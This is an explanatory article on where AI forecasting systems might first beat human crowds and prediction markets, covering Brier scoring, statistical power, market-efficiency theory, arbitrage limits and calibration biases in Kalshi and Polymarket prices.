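# Where AI forecasters could beat the crowd first, and what that shows about their capabilities

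## Forecasts, crowds and how they are scored

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of estimating how likely a future event is from news, statistics and past experience, when no settled mathematical model gives the answer. A probability forecast gives that estimate as a number, such as a 70% chance that a central bank cuts its interest rate in March. The question needs a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding what happened. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives the typical example of whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. That question is settled, or "resolved", by the statistics office's release of 13 August. Judging whether 70% was the right number takes a long record rather than one outcome, because events with a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times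 in ten.

Language models have had such records for a few years. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant answer of 50% in a live tournament in 2023. The best AI forecasters now come close to the best human ones, though few have beaten a well-traded market price. AI forecasters are unlikely to overtake people on every kind of question at once. Which kinds come first depends on how the human forecast is produced and what counts as beating it.

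### The human yardsticks

On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens. At a price of 60 cents, traders who think the event is more than 60% likely expect to profit by buying, and those who think it is less likely expect to profit by selling. A price of 60 cents therefore implies a probability of roughly 60%.

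Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, submit probabilities directly instead of trading. The platform publishes a community prediction, which is the median (the middle value) of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones.

Two other benchmarks use selected forecasters. Superforecasters got their name from a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year moved the most accurate 2% into teams of their own, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, also credit the project's success to training against common biases, incentives for rigorous thinking and better ways of combining answers. Metaculus hires professional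 forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Each has forecast at least 176 questions that have since resolved, and the median Pro has forecast over 900. Metaculus estimates that all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of its forecasters.

Averaging people's forecasts reduces error when they disagree. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.70, and two people forecast 0.50 and 0.80. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.025. The mean of their forecasts is 0.65, and its squared error is only 0.0025. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the two forecasts. In a group of any size, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. So the mean never does worse than the average member, and it gains most where people disagree most. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares, however many people join.

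The median adds some protection against wild answers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both the median and the mean on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability. On squared error against the outcomes, the general public's median scored 0.145 and its mean 0.159. For superforecasters, who give fewer wild answers, the two were nearly equal, at 0.111 and 0.112. The superforecaster crowd averaged only eight people per question.

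### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is a language model with a program around it, the scaffold, that organises its searching, reasoning and averaging. The model receives the question, the resolution rule and the date, then looks for evidence in news and databases. In current designs it reads each result before choosing the next query. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that does this for up to ten steps, after each of which it updates a provisional probability and a short summary of the evidence on both sides. A single run may miss an article or settle on the wrong base rate (how often events of that sort usually happen), so the scaffold repeats the whole process. Murphy's agent does five runs and combines the answers. The AIA Forecaster (Alur and colleagues), built by a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, does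 ten and adds a supervisor model that finds where the runs disagree and searches again to settle those points. Its last step is recalibration. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so the system moves them outwards with a formula called Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by √3 and turns 60% into 67%. Much simpler systems can already compete. According to Metaculus, its in-house bots do one internet search, run one simple prompt five times and submit an aggregate.

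### The Brier score

Most studies measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The squaring has a purpose. A simpler rule would award each forecaster the probability they had placed on what actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tries that rule on a fair die. Someone who knows that a six has a chance of about 17% earns 0.72 on average by saying so, and 0.80 by saying 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, honesty pays best. Let *q* be the true chance, given everything knowable at the time, and *p* the forecast. Then

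expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. The second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a one-in-ten chance.

A low Brier score may therefore reflect easy questions. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning scores 0.09 without using any information about that day's weather. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) guards against this by comparing each model with a forecast that gives the base rate for every question. A harder comparison is with the market price. *TimeSeek* (2026) defines the Brier skill score as one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the market's, so a forecaster who scores above zero beats the market. The skill score can mislead when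 the market's forecasts are very close to the outcomes. If the market's Brier score is 0.01 and the AI's is 0.02, the skill score is −1, though both did very well.

When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. If it rains on 10% of days, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. A good forecaster must also tell the rainy days from the dry ones, which statisticians call resolution. An overconfident forecaster with good resolution is more dangerous in practice, because they can still get a good Brier score. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* reports calibration separately for that reason, since anyone who weighs a probability against costs needs the probability to be accurate. Recalibration seems to help some models more than others. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the gain at 0.016 Brier points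 on yes-or-no questions for bots in two quarters of Metaculus tournaments, whereas Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ForecastBench now reports the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a constant forecast of 50% earns 50. The index was first described as strictly proper, meaning that only honest forecasts maximise the expected score. The Forecasting Research Institute later withdrew that claim, but the ranking of forecasters does not change. Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. Its peer score is 100 times a forecaster's average lead over everyone else on that logarithmic scale.

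### Why so many contests end in ties

Suppose an event's true probability is 0.70, the crowd forecasts 0.60 and the AI forecasts 0.68. The AI is the better forecaster here, with an error of two percentage points against the crowd's ten.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.2200 |
| AI, 0.68 | 0.1024 | 0.4624 | 0.2104 |
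| AI's lead | +0.0576 | −0.1024 | +0.0096 |

The AI's expected Brier score is 0.0096 better than the crowd's, but it loses to the crowd on three questions in ten, and each loss is larger than each gain on the other seven. Its Brier skill score relative to the crowd is 1 − 0.2104/0.2200, or 0.044. Even a forecaster who knew the true chance exactly would reach only 0.045, because irreducible uncertainty makes up nearly all of both the AI's and the crowd's Brier scores.

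Suppose the two forecast many independent questions of this kind. On each question, the lead takes one of two values that lie 0.16 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.16 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.0733. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's general formula for the variance, 4*q*(1 − *q*) times the squared difference between the two forecasts, gives the same figure. The standard error of the average lead over *n* questions is 0.0733/√*n*. For the expected lead to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, √*n* must be greater than 2 × 0.0733/0.0096, or 15.3, which takes about 230 questions. Even then, the measured lead will fall short of the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the lead takes about 360 questions, even with a slightly looser test.

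Few forecasting contests have enough questions to reliably separate forecasters of similar skill. When ten Pros met the best bots on 99 questions in early 2026, the gap between the teams was well inside the margin of error, and Metaculus rightly warned that this didn't prove they were equal. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives a rule of thumb that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), letting AI forecasters confer on 202 tournament questions improved their logarithmic scores by 0.020 in one set-up and 0.022 in another, but only the smaller gain was statistically significant, because results in the other set-up varied twice as much.

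Comparing forecasters on identical questions is essential, since Murphy attributes 62% of the variation in scores to how hard the questions are. The number of questions can also overstate how much evidence a study has. The largest test in *AIA Forecaster* has 1,610 questions, but they come from 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, and five forecasts about the same event are far from independent.

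### Three meanings of beating the crowd

An AI can score better than a crowd by getting a lower Brier score on the same questions. It can add information to the crowd's forecast, so that a blend of the two does better than the crowd alone. Or it can make money by trading against a market price. People often treat one of these claims as if it implied another, but each can be true without the others.

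Alur and colleagues found that an AI's forecasts can add information to a market's even when they score worse. On their 1,610 market questions, the market scored 0.111 and the AI, which had not seen the price, scored 0.126. A blend with about a third of its weight on the AI scored better than either, at 0.106. Blending should help in this way when two forecasters make different mistakes. For example, if the crowd's typical error is 0.10, the AI's is 0.15 and the errors are unrelated, the best blend puts 31% of its weight on the AI and cuts the crowd's avoidable squared error by about the same proportion.

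An AI that is shown the market price and merely repeats it ties with the market. *The copier line* (2026) calculates that a forecaster who did this on ForecastBench's market questions would earn a Brier Index of 70.93. An AI that scores better than the price it was shown has added something to the crowd's forecast, but its score doesn't show whether it could do without that forecast.

Making a profit takes more than a better forecast. In the worked example, the AI could buy a contract for 60 cents that it values at 68, which gives it an edge of eight cents. Fees and the difference between buying and selling prices reduce that edge, and the stake stays locked up until the question resolves. Buying also pushes the price up, so an edge can earn only so much money before trading removes it. That maximum is the edge's capacity, and it is limited by liquidity, the amount a trader can buy or sell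 before the price moves. In 2010, MacKay won his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over a colleague who had submitted the bookmakers' odds. He thinks he was probably lucky, and the margin was smaller than the bookmakers' cut.

A forecaster with a real edge can still lose money by betting too much. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets are at even money, wealth grows fastest when the player stakes a fifth of the bankroll on each toss. A player who stakes half of it each time loses nearly all of it in the long run, even though every bet is favourable. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore object to ranking AI forecasters by trading profit, which mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. A trader can also skip every question on which the price looks right, so an AI with a worse average score than the market may still make money, provided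 it can tell which of its disagreements with the market to trust.

### Where an AI might lead first

Little-watched questions are an obvious place where AI forecasters could beat the crowd first. A market price based on a handful of trades may not reflect facts that anyone could find with a search. *TimeSeek* suggests this as a reason why some models beat market prices soon after a market opens and trail them near its close. Data-heavy questions are another candidate, because they require patience with numbers more than insight. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench generates many of its questions from databases of economic statistics, share prices and armed conflicts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* contrasts such questions with those its clients ask, which involve novel situations and thin data. The contrast is real, although the company has an interest in drawing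 it because it sells superforecasters' work.

On fast-moving questions, an AI forecaster's advantage would be speed. When Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that his company would release its Grok 4 model just after 4 July, the market's probability of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%, and only a forecaster who acted before the jump could have gained from the news. Highly uncertain questions leave the crowd more room for error, since a price of 98% can be at most two points too low, but they also make an advantage harder to prove. If the errors are the same size, it takes nearly three times as many questions to show that one forecaster is better when the true chance is 50% as when it is 10%.

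There are too many questions for people to forecast them all, and most of those that a firm or a ministry could usefully ask have no crowd forecast for an AI to beat. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* counts more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket alone. In Metaculus's tournament, the Pros forecast on 99 of the 297 questions that the bots answered.

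## Why a crowd's price can be wrong, in economic theory

An AI forecaster can beat a market price only where the price is wrong, and a long-standing economic theory implies that prices are seldom wrong in ways anyone could have known. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Competition should make markets efficient. If a contract on an event trades at 60 cents and a new report makes the event 70% likely, readers of the report expect to gain ten cents by buying, and their purchases push the price up to 70 cents. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* lists competition, fairly free entry and low costs of information as the conditions for efficiency.

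Fama (1991), in a sequel also called *Efficient Capital Markets*, accepted that the strong claim holds only if gathering information and trading on it cost nothing, which is rarely true. A weaker, more sensible version is that prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer covers the cost.

### Why research has to pay

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices cannot reflect all information if research costs money. If they did, traders could do just as well by trading on the price alone, so nobody would pay for research. But the price would then reflect no research, and the first trader to do some would make money, so that situation couldn't last either.

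Their solution is "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough to pay the people who correct them. In their model, an asset's payoff has one part that traders can learn by paying a cost *c* and another that nobody can learn. Informed traders buy when the news is good, which raises the price, and the rest try to read the news from the price. They can do so only imperfectly, because the price also moves with random changes in how much of the asset is for sale. Traders switch between doing research and watching the price until both pay equally well. At that point

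Var(payoff | price) = exp(2*ac*) × Var(payoff | research),

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. The left side is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only the price, and the variance on the right is what remains for someone who has done the research. If research is free, the two are equal and the price contains everything. If *ac* is 0.05, the price-watcher faces about 10% more uncertainty than the researcher.

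Random buying and selling by careless traders directly makes prices less informative, but it also hides what the informed traders are doing. That makes research more profitable, so more people do it, and in the model the two effects cancel exactly. A market full of amateurs is therefore not an easy target for an AI forecaster if it is also large enough to attract professionals.

Cheaper research makes prices more informative. It also leaves traders with less to disagree about, and Grossman and Stiglitz expect little trading in markets where nearly everyone is informed. So if every trader could run the same AI forecaster for a few dollars, most of the benefit would be a more informative price. A trader can profit from an AI forecaster only if it is cheaper or better than the research other traders use.

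### Why traders leave gaps open

A trader who knows that a price is wrong can still lose money betting against it. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that nearly all real arbitrage needs money and carries risk, unlike the textbook version. In their example, contracts for the same German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down deposits of 6,500 marks. If the prices meet, the trader gains 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000. A trader who cannot find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though it would have paid off in the end.

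Most such traders manage other people's money, and their clients can judge them only by results. Suppose clients withdraw one mark for every mark a fund loses. A fund that is down 20% then has 60% of its money left, just when the mispricing and the expected return are greatest. Shleifer and Vishny describe something similar in American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Funds that looked for undervalued companies bought heavily as prices fell, lost most of the money they managed and had to sell, which pushed prices down further. The shares then did very well, but many of the funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

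Professional arbitrageurs therefore concentrate on markets where they can estimate a value with some confidence and profit from it soon, such as bonds and currencies, and avoid volatile bets that are slow to pay. Buying shares that were cheap relative to the companies' assets had beaten the American stock index only about 60% of the time over one year, but far more reliably over five. Shleifer and Vishny expect traders with short track records to avoid such bets, and AI forecasters usually have short track records.

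A prediction-market contract has an end date, and a trader who has paid for it in full faces no demands for more money. But the money stays tied up until then, and a contract that costs 60 cents and is worth 68 still becomes worthless 32% of the time. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, show how much the wait matters even when there is no risk. Polymarket lists some events as a set of contracts of which exactly one will pay a dollar, such as one for each candidate in an election. If all the "yes" contracts together cost 97 cents, buying the set locks in a profit of three cents, but only at settlement. Polymarket lets traders convert "no" contracts into cash and "yes" contracts immediately, but not the reverse. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, the researchers found 2,098 episodes of mispricing where no conversion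 was available and only 36 where one was.

In earlier trading records, about 97% of an estimated $1.12 million in arbitrage profit came through the conversion. The typical profit per conversion fell from about a dollar in mid-2024 to eight cents by early 2026, which suggests that competition has left little profit in closing these gaps. These gaps are also the easiest mispricings to find, because prices that contradict each other cannot all be right, whatever the outcome. An AI forecaster that disagrees with a single price has to wait for the market to settle and may be wrong.

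### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how large a gap has to be before research pays. Suppose research shows that an event is more likely than its price implies, by an edge *e*, and that each contract bought raises the price by *k*. Economists call this price impact Kyle's lambda, after a 1985 model that Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, adapts to prediction markets. The first contract earns an expected profit of about *e*, the next one *e* − *k*, the one after that *e* − 2*k*, and so on until the price has risen by *e* and there is nothing left to gain. The trader buys *e*/*k* contracts at an average profit of *e*/2, so the expected profit is

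(*e*/*k*) × (*e*/2) = *e*²/(2*k*).

Research that costs *C* pays only if this profit is larger than *C*, which means that

*e* > √(2*kC*).

In a market where *k* is $0.000012, about 830 contracts move the price by one cent. If a human analyst's research costs $500, gaps of up to about 11 percentage points are not worth closing. If an AI forecaster's research costs $8, the limit falls to about 1.4 points. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which adds a market 100 times thinner and one 100 times deeper.

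| | Thin market | Middling market | Deep market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts that move the price by one cent | 8 | 830 | 83,000 |
| Smallest gap that repays $500 of research | none | 11 points | 1.1 points |
| Smallest gap that repays $8 of research | 14 points | 1.4 points | 0.14 points |
| Profit from a 10-point gap, before research costs | $4 | $417 | $41,700 |

In the thin market, no pricing error is large enough to cover a human analyst's $500 fee. Even if the price were 50 cents and the event were certain, buying every contract worth having would earn only $104. The price can therefore stay far from the right value until someone can do the research for $8. In the deep market, human research has already brought the price to within about a point of the right value. An AI forecaster could profit there only if its probabilities were accurate to within a point, and proving that would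 take a very long record. By this rule, cheap research should pay first in thin, little-watched markets.

However, the profit available on each market is small. If human analysts close every gap worth more than the research it requires, any gap they leave is worth at most what that research would have cost. In this example, an AI forecaster could profit by at most $492 per market, however deep the market is, so it would need more than 2,000 markets to make a million dollars. The questions also need to differ from one another, because human analysts can spread the cost of research over similar questions. An analyst who builds a model of city temperatures, for instance, can use it for hundreds of weather contracts. A general-purpose AI forecaster has its largest cost advantage on one-off questions, for which nobody would build a model.

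The rule leaves out fees, rivals and the fact that research often finds nothing. Fees raise the threshold proportionally more when research is cheap: a fee of one cent per contract raises the AI's threshold from 1.4 points to 2.4, and the analyst's from 11 to 12. If only one market in ten has a gap, the profit on that one has to pay for all ten searches, which raises the thresholds without fees from 1.4 and 11 points to 4.4 and 35. If four traders find the same gap and share the profit equally, each needs a gap twice as large, and if one of them is faster, the other three may get nothing. The rule also applies only if the trader buys one contract at a time as the price rises. A trader who had to pay the final price on the whole order would stop after closing half the gap and earn half as much.

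The most important omission is that the forecaster, rather than the price, may be wrong. If the best blend of the AI's forecast and the price gives the AI 31% of the weight, as in the earlier example, a ten-point disagreement is a real edge of only about three points. Profit rises with the square of the edge, so the real profit is about a tenth of what the disagreement suggests. Someone who uses the AI's raw probability in the break-even rule will make many trades that lose money.

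The rule applies to prices that people can trade against. A Metaculus median offers no trading profits to attract researchers, so its accuracy depends on forecasters' interest in the question and in their scores. If few of them care about a question, the forecast can stay bad even when the research would be easy.

### What research cannot buy

Some information can't be found by searching. In the hours before the US–Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, six newly created Polymarket accounts bought "yes" contracts for as little as ten cents and made about $1.2 million in total. Nechepurenko lists similar cases involving corporate announcements and a celebrity engagement, and cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir that traders made about $143 million in anomalous profits on Polymarket over two years. The estimate comes from a statistical screen for large, well-timed and profitable bets, so it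 may include some profits that came from luck.

Insiders make prices more accurate, but they put an AI forecaster that reads only public sources at a disadvantage. If their buying moves a price from 10 cents to 30 and the news has not changed, the AI will judge the contract overpriced and sell it to people who know more. So a wide gap between the price and the public evidence can mean that traders have neglected the question, or that some of them know the answer. The second explanation is most likely in markets on military action and company announcements.

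Even a forecaster with everyone's private information would face irreducible uncertainty. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin twice, and the question is whether both tosses will be heads. The best possible forecast is 25%, and its expected Brier score is 0.1875. A forecaster who sees the first toss should move to 0% after tails or 50% after heads, which lowers the expected score to 0.125. Nobody can do better until the second toss. Irreducible uncertainty therefore depends on the date of the forecast, and it usually shrinks as the event approaches.

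How much uncertainty is irreducible also depends on who is forecasting. If a minister has made a decision but told nobody, the decision is certain to the minister but effectively random to everyone else. The irreducible uncertainty in a real question can only be estimated, because nobody observes the true probability. A price of 50 cents may be badly wrong, or exactly right because the outcome really is a toss-up.

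### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can gain on a crowd by having less bias, more information or less noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates the three with a statistical model. In the model, all past and future influences on an event add up to a hidden total, *Z*\*, and the event happens if this total is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of the total, *Z*, from the evidence they have seen. Bias is the average of *Z* minus the average of *Z*\*, so a biased forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low across many questions. Information is the covariance of *Z* with *Z*\*, which measures how much the forecaster's impressions move with what decides the outcome. Noise is the remaining variation in *Z*.

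The researchers illustrate the differences with the two coin tosses. The Brier scores in the table follow from their example.

| Forecaster | Forecast of two heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss but thinks heads come up 60% of the time (bias) | 0% or 60% | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

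The noisy forecaster does worse than someone who knows only the base rate. But noise is the easiest error for a crowd to remove. If many people each react to a different unrelated toss, their errors cancel out and their average forecast is about 25%. Averaging does not remove a shared bias, however, and it pools information badly. Suppose half the crowd has seen the first toss land heads and the other half has seen the second land heads. Everyone forecasts 50%, so the average is also 50%, even though together they know that the answer is yes.

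Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made 30 days before each question was settled. For typical individuals, removing all noise would cut the Brier score by about 50%, removing bias would cut it by about 25%, and complete information would account for the remaining 25%. Complete information here means knowing everything, including facts that did not yet exist, so the last share combines what a better search could have found with uncertainty that no search could have removed. The model may also count some systematic errors as noise if it does not describe them well. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals, and lower noise explained about half the difference.

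These shares describe individuals, whose forecasts are much noisier than a crowd's. A follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), found that averaging untrained people's probabilities improved their Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 because the average was more biased and less informed. Two prediction markets run during the same tournament were less noisy, less biased and better informed than individuals, and they combined scattered information better than any of the statistical methods that needed no record of past forecasts.

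An AI forecaster that averages several runs reduces random error, as human crowds already do by combining many people's forecasts. This may be enough to beat a single expert, but it gives little advantage over a large crowd's median, and probably less over a busy market.

A forecaster who corrects a shared bias can beat even a large crowd. Most groups in the Good Judgment Project overestimated the probability of changes from the status quo, and one adjustment would have improved their forecasts on many questions. Under the break-even rule, that makes the adjustment very cheap research. Any trader can apply a known correction, so such biases should disappear quickly from active markets. They are more likely to last in unpaid crowds and in markets where bets take a long time to pay out.

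Forecasters have to gather information separately for each question, so an AI forecaster's low costs should help most with this task. Satopää and colleagues found that most people were about equally ignorant on distant questions, and that differences in what they knew emerged as the event came closer and news appeared. An AI forecaster that reads everything should therefore gain most as the event approaches, provided it reads the news before traders do. It has less to gain over superforecasters, who may already be using most of the relevant public information.

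## Where prediction-market prices have been wrong

In theory, pricing errors should last where research costs more than traders can earn from it, where bets take a long time to pay out, and where traders share a bias. Exchanges keep records of trades and outcomes, so researchers can check where prices have been wrong.

The broadest check appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead collected 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money market. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, which Tabarrok (2026) called no surprise in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. They were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). After that, they became more accurate mainly because traders got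 better at telling which events would happen.

NEWSru.co.il reports that prediction-market platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Most groups in the Good Judgment Project had also expected too much change. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) gives a possible example. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%, and the price later fell to 5%. The fall doesn't prove that the first price was wrong, since reassuring news may have arrived in between, and it would take many such markets to show a bias.

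A trader could exploit this bias by betting against every alarming event. Suppose a contract trades at 10 cents and the event's true chance is 7%. Someone who sells the contract gains 10 cents 93 times in 100 and loses 90 cents the other seven times, for an average profit of three cents. But insiders are most active in markets on military action, so the seller's losing bets may be the ones where the buyer had inside information.

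### What a calibrated price can miss

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is too low a standard, because a market could meet it by pricing every team at 50 cents in a sport without draws.

The same problem can hide a large opportunity. Suppose 1,000 contracts all trade at 50 cents, and 500 pay out. The prices are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.25. But a search of local news would have sorted the contracts into 500 with a 70% chance of paying out and 500 with a 30% chance. A forecaster who did the search would score 0.21, and could expect to make 20 cents a contract by buying the first group and selling the second. A calibration study would show nothing wrong with this market, because it compares prices only with outcomes.

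Researchers have to compare prices with forecasts that use other evidence from the same time to find out whether the prices miss information. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) makes this comparison using five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities. In six of them, the market was more accurate than the best single public forecast, the National Blend of Models. Across all seven, the market's typical error was already about 10% smaller after the first hour of trading. From one release to the next, the official forecast moved four times as far towards the market's forecast as the market's moved towards it.

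Some traders have probably built a model for daily temperatures, since one model serves for hundreds of contracts. That could reduce the early lead an AI forecaster might be expected to have on such a data-heavy subject. Markets on infectious disease have done worse than those on temperature. In 2025 and 2026, Polymarket's prices for US flu hospitalisations and measles cases did not beat standard benchmarks.

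### Calibration by subject and time

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts to measure how calibration varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trade. For each group of trades, Le fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price.

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the prices are calibrated. When *a* is close to 0, prices are too close to 50% if *b* is above 1 and too extreme if *b* is below 1. The AIA Forecaster's recalibration step has the same form.

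The table shows the chance implied by a Kalshi price of 70 cents, calculated from Le's values of *b*. The figures are approximate because they leave out *a*.

| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours left | A week to a month left | Over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 70% | 77% | 73% |
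| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 68% | 72% | 69% |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every stage. In most other subjects, prices were too close to 50% more than a month out but roughly calibrated near the end. A check that did not rely on the equation gave similar results. Events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather.

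Le found that weather prices were too extreme in the final two days. This can be consistent with Crosier's result, because Le measured whether the odds on individual contracts were right, while Crosier measured how close the market's expected temperature came to the actual one. Traders can have the best estimate of tomorrow's temperature and still be too sure of it. In that case, an AI forecaster could beat the odds by using the same estimate with a more realistic margin of error.

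The exact figures are uncertain because, by Le's estimate, about half of the variation in *b* is noise. In politics, for example, *b* drops to 0.93 between one and three hours before the close, but is above 1.3 in the periods just before and after. The political pattern is the most robust, and it also appears on Polymarket, where *b* averages 1.45. However, the two exchanges list many of the same elections, so the second result is not fully independent of the first.

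If the pattern lasts, a forecaster could beat political prices without knowing anything about politics. A program that multiplied the log-odds of every political price by 1.5 would probably have scored better than the market in these data. An AI forecaster that has seen the price should therefore get credit for political insight only if it beats the corrected price.

### Why political prices sit too close to 50%

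Le describes the pattern without claiming to know its cause. Earlier betting research offers several explanations, including attitudes to risk, misjudged probabilities and market design.

Disagreement among traders with limited money could by itself push a price away from their average estimate. Suppose traders' estimates of an event's chance are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, averaging 80%. Each stakes the same amount, buying "yes" if the price looks too low and "no" if it looks too high. At a price of 71 cents, about 71% of the traders buy "yes" and 29% buy "no". A "no" contract costs only 29 cents, so the smaller group can buy as many contracts as the larger one, and the price settles there, nine points below the average estimate. The gap may be largest on political questions because people who have read the same news still disagree about them, but that is a guess.

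Long waits would add to the effect. A trader who is certain that a candidate priced at 5 cents will lose has to put up 95 cents to earn 5, a return of 5.3%. If the election is a year away, that isn't much better than interest. So longshots can stay overpriced even when well-informed traders know it. But waiting cannot explain why political prices were still too close to 50% on the last day.

In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices were less accurate in larger trades. The value of *b* was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. In other subjects, size made little difference. Under standard theories of trading, large orders should make prices more accurate because they are more likely to come from people with private information.

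DL News describes a study of political markets whose researchers attributed much of the volatility to traders reacting to one another. They also criticised Polymarket for letting people stake almost unlimited sums, which allows one trader to move a whole market. But Le found a clear effect of trade size only on Kalshi. The effect on Polymarket was smaller and could easily have been chance, so unlimited stakes are unlikely to be the main reason.

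### Favourites and longshots

When prices are too close to 50%, unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones cost too little. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias and have documented it in horse racing for decades. Studies of Kalshi and Polymarket have found it too, including work on Kalshi by Bürgi and colleagues that Le cites.

Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, compared prices with payouts in the complete trading record of Polymarket's first exchange, which ran from November 2022 to April 2026. Contracts that traded below 10 cents cost 5.2 cents on average and paid out 0.23 cents less, a loss of about 4%. The largest gain was on contracts between 80 and 90 cents, which paid out 0.98 cents more than they cost, or just over 1%.

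These errors are real but too small for most traders to exploit. Qin and Yang estimate that the spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) is about 1.5 cents in a typical political market and 0.7 cents in a typical cryptocurrency market. The bias would be very hard to detect in an ordinary forecasting contest. A forecaster who corrected it perfectly on contracts priced at about 85 cents would need roughly 20,000 independent questions before their expected lead in Brier score exceeded two standard errors.

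An average over a whole exchange can hide larger errors in particular subjects. Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) puts sport at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and sports prices are close to calibrated for most of a market's life. In Le's data, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the close was underpriced by more than ten cents, a gap well worth trading on if it is real.

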